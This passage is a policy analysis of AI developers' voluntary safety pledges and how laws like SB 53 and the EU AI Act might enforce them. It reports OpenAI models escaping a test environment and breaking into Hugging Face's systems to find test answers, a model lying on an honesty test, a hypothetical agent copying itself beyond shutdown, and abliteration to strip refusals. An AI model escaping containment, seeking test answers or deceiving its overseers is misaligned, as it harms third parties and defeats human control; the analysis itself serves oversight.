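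Other companies avoided the same promise in similar ways. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days after releasing it. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was not a frontier model because some of its other models did better on many benchmarks. PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

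### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned OpenAI's own safety framework. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when companies change or breach their safety policies, argued that under the framework, this rating meant OpenAI should also have put safeguards against misalignment in place before using the model widely inside the company. Examples of misalignment include a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research.

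In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had no evidence that the model had this ability, but it admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes. It was already monitoring the model's internal use, but only after the fact, and it said this wouldn't meet the standard for such safeguards.

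According to the same report, American government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). This did not directly test long-range autonomy, but it makes it harder to be as confident as OpenAI is.

A California law by then required large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

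OpenAI announced this interpretation of its framework in the same document as the release, after the model had reached the threshold. The interpretation may well reflect what OpenAI meant to write, but if it had corrected the framework a few months earlier, outsiders could have debated the rule before a product depended on it.

The argument returned in July 2026 over a more serious incident. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.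 OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several safety specialists thought the models had crossed that threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that on a plain reading they had, but he saw room for dispute because the unknown flaws have to be "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack may not have been serious enough. His doubt applies only to the first route to Critical, since the second depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the attack was new.

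OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High. It didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could no longer rely on its February argument about autonomy. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, which OpenAI didn't address in its statement.

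### The Midas Project's other cases

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, describes two more cases. The first is the clearest of all, because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, xAI published a full framework. In it, the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for programming. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself, as programming models often do.

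The second case concerns an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Google's Gemini model reasons for longer. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new version of Deep Think, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, because Deep Think ran on that model. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. Google may have tested it properly, but users couldn't see the results during that week.

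The Midas Project is a party to these disputes and wants stronger rules, so its conclusions warrant more caution than the dates and scores it reports. Some of its descriptions also depend on how a framework is interpreted, as the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

### Does cost explain which promises lapse?

Companies have mostly kept promises that also serve their business, such as describing what their models can do and joining industry forums. They have been less reliable about work due just before or after a release, including safety reports, outside tests and new evaluations of upgraded models. Promises to stop have lapsed because the top four companies in the index have weakened them.

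Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, it might have had to slow down while its competitors continued, so its staff had a strong reason not to reach that finding. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But such pressure can matter even when a company is honest, because test results are often inconclusive and somebody has to interpret them.

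The disputes over released models fit this account. In each, the company interpreted an unclear point in the way that let it release its model. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI read an extra condition into its framework, and xAI exempted a programming model from its honesty limit.

Keeping these promises is a burden mainly because it can delay a release. OpenAI's red teams spent more than 3,500 hours attacking part of its cybersecurity safeguards before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, so the company was willing to pay for a good deal of safety work. Google said its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro were already complete, and summarizing them would have cost almost nothing by its standards. But waiting for the summary could have postponed the launch in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

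Cost does much less to explain why companies neglected promises that were cheap to keep. Half the White House signatories showed no sign of rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, though such schemes are inexpensive and work better when people know about them. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so parts of the pledge had little to do with their business. Others may have neglected their promises because they noticed that nobody was checking. Writing a safety framework takes some staff time and delays nothing. IBM and Samsung could easily have afforded to write one, but they were among the signatories that missed the Seoul deadline.

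## What happens to a company that breaks a promise?

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the White House Accord contains penalties. A company that breaks one of these promises can still face legal consequences, because customers can copy the promise into a contract, a regulator can treat it as a misleading claim, and legislators can turn it into a legal duty.

### Critics, customers and investors

Public criticism is the quickest sanction and usually the weakest. When sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of a breach of trust over Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company replied that it had kept its commitments, and their vague wording made that hard to disprove. An accident puts more pressure on a company. In August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks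 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Customers can switch to another developer, but they mostly pay for what a model can do, and many would rather have a new model three weeks early than wait for a safety report. Banks and hospitals have more reason to care about a broken promise, since a careless developer could expose their data.

Investors can sue if a company misleads them and they lose money as a result. That makes a statement to securities regulators, such as Anthropic's in November about its threshold for automated research, riskier to get wrong than a blog post. The right to sue doesn't help much if the company profited from breaking its promise, because investors can't sue over a danger to other people.

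### Misleading the public

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, an analysis by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that this power covers the 2023 White House pledges, although words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave the companies some leeway.

The FTC has already brought cases over privacy promises. It accused GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, and BetterHelp, an online therapy service, of disclosing personal data for advertising after promising to keep it confidential. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency also told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers, regardless of how or where they made them. A pledge made at a summit might count as such a commitment,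 though its main audience was governments.

The FTC would have to show that the company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. It would have a strong case against a developer that advertised tests for biological weapons and never ran them, but a much weaker one against a developer that promised to consult outsiders "as appropriate" and consulted nobody. It can do little about a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of competitors.

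For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. Its priorities also depend on the administration. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a policy of avoiding legal theories that might hold back AI while continuing to police deceptive claims. The FTC's proposed statement of 1 July 2026 was about companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers, which is not closely related to severe risk. However, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites news reports from the end of September that the FTC would probably escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

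The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, likes the idea of a voluntary pledge backed by possible FTC enforcement. But it points out that nobody has defined the sanctions for breaking the companies' latest pledge at the White House, or said whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It worries that officials could punish a developer through other means, such as export controls, with little need to justify themselves.

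State governments have similar powers, and California is now testing them. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its internal policies. It claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance.

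California is suing OpenAI for court orders, any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation the state proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. No court has ruled yet.

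Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not money. Private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which may be harder for an advocacy group than for a company whose servers were attacked.

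### Contracts and public purchasing

A summit pledge isn't a contract, but a buyer can make it part of one. For example, a hospital group buying a programming model could add a clause requiring the developer to follow its published safety framework and give 60 days' notice before weakening it. If the developer broke the clause, the hospitals could cancel or claim damages without having to prove deception or get a regulator's help.

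The clause protects only the hospitals that signed, and only up to whatever limit on liability the developer negotiated. People harmed by the model elsewhere can't use it. A small buyer may not get such a clause. Governments have more bargaining power because they buy on a large scale and can refuse any supplier that doesn't accept their terms. They can also use that power to weaken safety rules. California's legislators allowed for this in SB 53, which doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

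### Laws that turn promises into duties

Statutes are the strongest route to enforcement. Two now in force are especially relevant because they cover the same work as the Seoul commitments and apply to most of the leading developers.

| | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties for the most advanced | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
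| What they must do | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data; for the most advanced models, also address risks of large-scale harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general |
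| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Late 2026 | Enforcement powers since 2 August; the AI Office sent its first information requests that month | In force since 1 January; the governor has asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws |

A company that signs the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can use it as a Commission-approved way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Most leading Western developers have signed, but Meta refused, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed or to be meeting the Code's three chapters in some other way. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its easiest defence.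 Meta has the same legal duties but has to find its own way to prove that it meets them.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026), which a large company might fear more than a fine.

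So far the office has mainly asked companies for information. It sent one set of requests, covering security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, to companies it hasn't named. It sent another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer.

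SB 53 follows the voluntary system more closely. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators therefore kept the frameworks and made them compulsory. A large developer must explain how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The last requirement fills a gap in the Seoul commitments, whose signatories never said whether internal use counted as deployment.

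The law would also have settled the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro if it had been in force and the model had met the computing threshold. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. The law exempts third parties whose main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model, but Google could hardly have applied that exception to all its free users. A model card published 22 days later would have been late regardless of what Google called the release.

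SB 53 also has gaps. Developers can redact trade secrets, although they must describe and justify what they remove. The ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply, but a developer with more efficient training methods could build a very capable model below it. The state will review the definition every year from 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, though National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that employees can go to court over retaliation for reporting dangers.

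The US government could weaken both laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order seeks a uniform national AI policy and discourages state regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears that the Trump administration will treat European enforcement as an attack on American business, according to Dagens PS.

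### How a Seoul framework becomes evidence

xAI faced only embarrassment when it released a programming model in August 2025 that had lied 71.9% of the time on an honesty test, above the 50% limit in the company's own framework.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer today did what xAI did, and the law covered its model, the attorney general could cite the framework as the rule and the developer's published test results as proof that it was broken. The developer could argue in its defence, as xAI did, that the limit wasn't meant for programming models, and a judge would decide whether the framework supported that.

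A framework could matter even where no statute mentions it. If a model helps someone attack a hospital and the hospital sues the developer for negligence, the court has to decide what a careful developer would have done. The company's framework shows which precautions it thought necessary. The Cato Institute adds that if enough companies follow a pledge, courts might treat it as industry custom and apply it to developers that never signed, although that would take time and litigation.

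All this gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A promise to keep dishonesty "low" is much harder to violate than a limit of 50%. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, but not to make them strict or numerical. The developer can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could raise a threshold, release the model the next day and justify the change three weeks later.

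Companies can also make separate promises to the public and the state. Anthropic, for instance, has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company has two such documents, the more ambitious one may be harder to enforce.

It is uncertain how much the law has weakened promises. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. The bill was already before the legislature and may have prompted the change, but xAI also had plenty of commercial reasons to keep its options open. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework, which eight Seoul signatories had not done. Weak promises matter less under the EU's approach, because the AI Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to address severe risks, however little their own frameworks promise.

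### Would the fines deter anyone?

Breaking a promise is unprofitable on average only if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can gain $200 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, and that the chance of anyone detecting and proving the breach is 0.3. The penalty would have to be more than $200 million ÷ 0.3, or about $667 million. With a penalty of $500 million, the expected penalty would be $150 million, leaving the company $50 million ahead on average.

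The real maximum fines compare with that figure as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it would take to reach $667 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 667 violations |
| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million per violation | 67 violations |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | About 267,000 violations by one defendant |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | Turnover of about $22 billion |

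Under SB 53, the company would pay at most $1 million for a single violation that gained it $200 million, even if it were certain to be caught. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in amending the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the higher figure would have made little difference here. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. It might count one misleading statement on a website as a single violation, or as one for each Californian it misled.

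The EU fine is large enough to deter the biggest companies. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion, and the expected penalty is $900 million after allowing for the chance of escaping a fine. A company with a turnover of $10 billion would face a maximum of $300 million and an expected penalty of $90 million, so it would still gain from the breach. Fast-growing AI companies may be the hardest to deter, since the gain from getting ahead of a rival can be large compared with last year's sales.

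These figures also assume that a regulator imposes the maximum, which it may not. The 0.3 chance of detection may also be too high. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and Dagens PS reports an estimate that the work will probably need more than 150. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. If the chance of detection were 0.1, the necessary penalty would rise to $2 billion. Hiring inspectors and protecting whistleblowers can therefore deter as much as raising the fine.

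Taking away the profits from a broken promise, as California wants to do with OpenAI, may not be enough to deter a company. In the example, a company with a 30% chance of losing its $200 million gain would still keep $140 million on average. To remove that expected gain, the court would have to take the profits and add a penalty of about $467 million.

Fear of reputational damage could make up some of the difference. Under SB 53, a company that expected exposure to cost it $666 million in lost customers, staff and investment would have reason to keep its promise, and the $1 million fine would be almost irrelevant. A loss that large is conceivable if the breach leads to a serious accident, but much less likely if a safety report is late, because few customers will hear about it. Reputation is also a weak deterrent when people disagree about whether a company broke its promise, and nearly all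 the disputes over frameworks so far have been about what the wording meant. A finding by a court or regulator could strengthen the deterrent even if the fine were small, because the company could no longer present the breach as a difference of interpretation.

The calculation gives a company only one motive and leaves out people's consciences. Many people who write safety frameworks want to follow them, but a rule also has to work on companies that don't care.

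### Promises to slow down together

Companies may also get into trouble under competition law for keeping a promise. American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. If two airlines agree to run fewer flights, passengers have less choice and pay more. An agreement between AI developers to release better models more slowly could look similar to a court, even if the motive is safety.

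On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies coordinated on slowing AI development, largely on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that day urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed within hours. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

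The plaintiffs object to rival companies deciding among themselves whether to slow down, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that each company may slow down by its own decision, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

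The companies can answer that four executives expressing similar opinions in public is not an agreement, especially if nobody settled who would slow down, by how much or until when. They would find it harder to argue that competition is too dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

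Amodei had foreseen the problem. The essay asked the US government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, and that the Trump administration dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Without a waiver, companies can still ask the Justice Department, through its business review procedure, whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

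Much of the pledges' content carries little legal risk. The Seoul signatories each promised to test their own models and set their own thresholds, which leaves them free to compete on everything else. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous biology questions also does little to restrict what customers can buy. The risk is greater if companies all promise to stop at the same threshold, or exchange release dates so that nobody goes first.

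Anthropic's current policy nearly requires such an exchange. One of its two conditions for a promised delay is strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model has contained catastrophic risk better than Anthropic has. Collecting that evidence means learning a lot about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards. A government or an independent auditor could collect it with less legal risk than the companies would face by talking to one another. A legislature could remove most of the risk by requiring all of the companies to make the same pause.

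## What did the White House Accord and the Paris Call add in 2026?

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a joint pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026, eleven days after subscribers sued the four companies over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. The pledge, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers how each company should supervise itself. Six weeks later, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also known as the Paris Declaration. It mostly covers what the signatories should build together, including a shared way of testing models. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both.

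### The Accord's four layers

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (SpaceXAI in the lawsuit) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

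The Accord's promises are about the frontier models that companies are building now, though its title suggests machines far cleverer than people. On the same day as the Accord, Trump ordered government agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", and The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the term appears only in the Accord's title.

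The document is only a page or two long. It calls on companies to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats, and that keep AI systems from hacking into other computers unintentionally
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems
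3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the safeguards operate as intended
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and hears from both the internal and the outside reviewers.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent inside a closed network. Its internal controls include a program that blocks any attempt to reach the internet and raises an alarm. The checking team finds that the program covers only 900 of the 1,000 test machines and has engineers add the rest. An outside auditor then plants a harmless script that tries to connect to the internet, and times the response. If nobody notices for nine hours, the auditor tells the board committee, which can ask the chief executive for an explanation. A manager in a hurry to finish the tests would find it hard to hide the problem from the checking team, the auditor and the board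 committee.

The committee could also decide that nine hours is acceptable. The Accord doesn't set a limit on risk, so a company can have excellent controls on a model that it shouldn't have built. The auditor checks whether safeguards work as the company intended, so a developer that aimed only to notice an intrusion within a day would pass if its safeguards did that.

### What the Accord leaves out

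Large American companies already have a similar system for their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, managers assess their own financial controls, an outside auditor examines them, and independent directors oversee the auditor. But Congress also required companies to publish the auditor's opinion, created a public board to register and inspect audit firms, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts.

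The Accord has no equivalent of those three measures. A company can keep its audits secret, and a firm that has never tested an AI model could call itself an auditor. A company that skips the audit faces no penalty. The board committee also offers less protection when one person controls the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power and can replace directors who object.

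The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to fill some of the gaps, for example by agreeing on what an auditor has to test and how quickly an alarm must go off. All four defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit signed the Accord, so their lawyers will probably watch the agenda closely, but a common standard for alarms carries little legal risk.

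Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, Hindustan Times reported. He didn't name any members, and The Free Press Journal found it unclear whether the committee's decisions would have any force.

### The case for self-supervision

The main argument for the Accord is that companies can act on it immediately, without first working out how to measure catastrophic risk or waiting for governments to agree. SaferAI's scores had already suggested that companies could improve most in governance by copying one another, and an internal audit team and a board committee are easy to copy.

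Some companies that are hard to recruit also signed the Accord, including Meta and xAI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI had deleted a promise of outside testing from its safety framework in August 2025. Agreeing to an outside auditor a year later was a real change for xAI, at least on paper.

A board committee may matter more than it seems, because directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American ones are, can be liable to shareholders if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. Once an auditor has told the committee in writing about the nine-hour delay, its members can't easily say later that they didn't know. Such lawsuits rarely succeed, though, and any compensation goes to the company and its shareholders. A hospital that the agent attacked would have to bring its own case.

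The Trump administration also seems unlikely to have hosted a stronger pledge. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Asked why the Accord's rules weren't tougher, he answered that the chief executives "love" America. Even if they do, audits are also meant to catch well-intentioned mistakes, and his answer doesn't explain why audit results should stay private.

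Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The signatories suggested that legislators might later turn it into law, in which case companies will already have the teams and the auditors. Without a law, the public will have to trust each company's account of its own checks.

### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about fifty participants on 9 November, some in person at the Élysée Palace and many by video. They included political leaders, researchers, company executives and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The meeting followed up on talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

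Two governments published different lists of who signed.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six |
| Other governments | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies on both lists | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same nine |
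| Other companies | Sakana AI | None |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that the declaration remains open to new endorsements and that the list is being updated. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain took part in the meeting, so they probably agreed to sign slightly later than the others. This would explain the three extra governments on the list Government.nl published the next day, but not why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), says the prime minister joined the call and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but doesn't mention a signature.

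The texts also differ by one word, "verification". In Canada's copy, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list. The addition is welcome, but the signatories didn't say who would verify what.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the three Chinese developers that had joined the Seoul commitments aren't on either list. Of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul or later, only Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in Paris.

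Several of the newcomers don't build the kind of frontier models that worried the Seoul signatories. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, Black Forest Labs is best known for generating images, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models made by others. OpenAI also signed, a few months after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

### The three Paris commitments

The signatories first commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want to base it on shared technical standards and testing tools, and to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. They expect the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to help make results comparable between countries.

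They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for such material. Anyone comparing two companies' models now has to search through safety reports that use different tests and thresholds. With a standard format, both companies might have to report how often their model completed the same simulated attack, using the same tools and the same amount of computing power. Global News suggested that this would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models.

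But nobody has decided who will run the repository or what counts as sensitive. A developer could withhold an embarrassing score by claiming that publishing it would help attackers. The repository may end up with more results on the least dangerous subjects than on any others.

The second commitment, on responsibility and accountability, contains most of the promises that apply only to companies. It also contains one promise by all the signatories, to ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.

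This is the strongest wording in the document, and it could move the choice of standards from companies to governments. In Seoul, each company promised to stay below thresholds it had chosen itself. Under the Paris Call, developers would have promised to follow a standard if a government recognised it, even where no law required them to.

But the promise has little effect until an authority has a standard. The United States has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models, and California's SB 53 may not count because it is a state law. The signatories also didn't settle which country's authority applies. If Norway recognised a stricter test than other countries, OpenAI could argue that it had to pass that test only for Norwegian users, or that, as an American company, it answers to American authorities.

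The third commitment is to share information and build early-warning systems for serious incidents. The wording here is more cautious. The signatories call rapid alerts essential, but only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

### What companies and governments each owe

The verbs show how much each party gave away.

| Who | What | How firm the wording is |
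|---|---|---|
| Companies | Disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit" |
| Companies | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "Commit", but only where appropriate and proportionate to the risk |
| Companies | Have ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use | "Commit" |
| Companies | Create a clear governance structure with independent oversight | "Committed to working on" |
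| Companies | Deal with people removing the safeguards from models | "Acknowledge the risk" |
| Governments | Give whistleblowers confidential channels, without fear of retaliation | "Commit" |
| Governments | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | "Recognize the need" |

The promise of disclosure is the easiest to check. It isn't qualified by "as appropriate", and releasing a model without any account of its known risks would plainly break it. But it sets no deadline, so a company could still publish three weeks after the release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

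The promise to support outside evaluators has so many qualifications that it is hard to break. The support should be appropriate, proportionate, and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already lets a safety institute test its models would have to continue, but one that has never allowed outside testing could say that refusing it is consistent with its existing practice.

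The shutdown promise goes further than anything agreed in Seoul because it explicitly covers training and internal use. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment at two in the morning and starts looking for passwords on another company's server. To keep the promise, the developer needs a way to stop the agent's processes. In practice, it also needs monitoring that detects the problem and somebody on duty with the authority to act.

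The company didn't promise to use the mechanism in any particular situation, and under the text, restrictions and pauses count as well as full shutdowns. The promise is also limited to operations within the developer's control. If the agent has copied itself to a server in another country, the developer can switch off its own computers but not that copy. Mistral AI and other companies that publish their models' parameters can't switch off the copies people have downloaded.

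The text also includes the term "abliteration", which means editing a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests, a risk with open-weight models. The companies acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they didn't promise a method. There may not be a reliable one yet, and several signatories depend on open models for their business.

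Governments promised less than companies did. Their only firm commitment of their own is the whistleblower channels, which are useful because an engineer who knows that a company left a bad result out of its report could tell officials without having to go to a newspaper. On liability, the governments combined two aims that may conflict, protecting people who suffer harm and giving AI companies legal certainty. For example, a hospital in Sierra Leone would want to be able to sue a foreign developer over a ransomware attack, while the developer would want to know the most it could have to pay.

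### Both pledges against Seoul

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None | None, but signatories follow standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| When to stop | Don't develop or deploy a model if its remaining risk is above the threshold | No rule | Be able to shut a model down; no rule on when |
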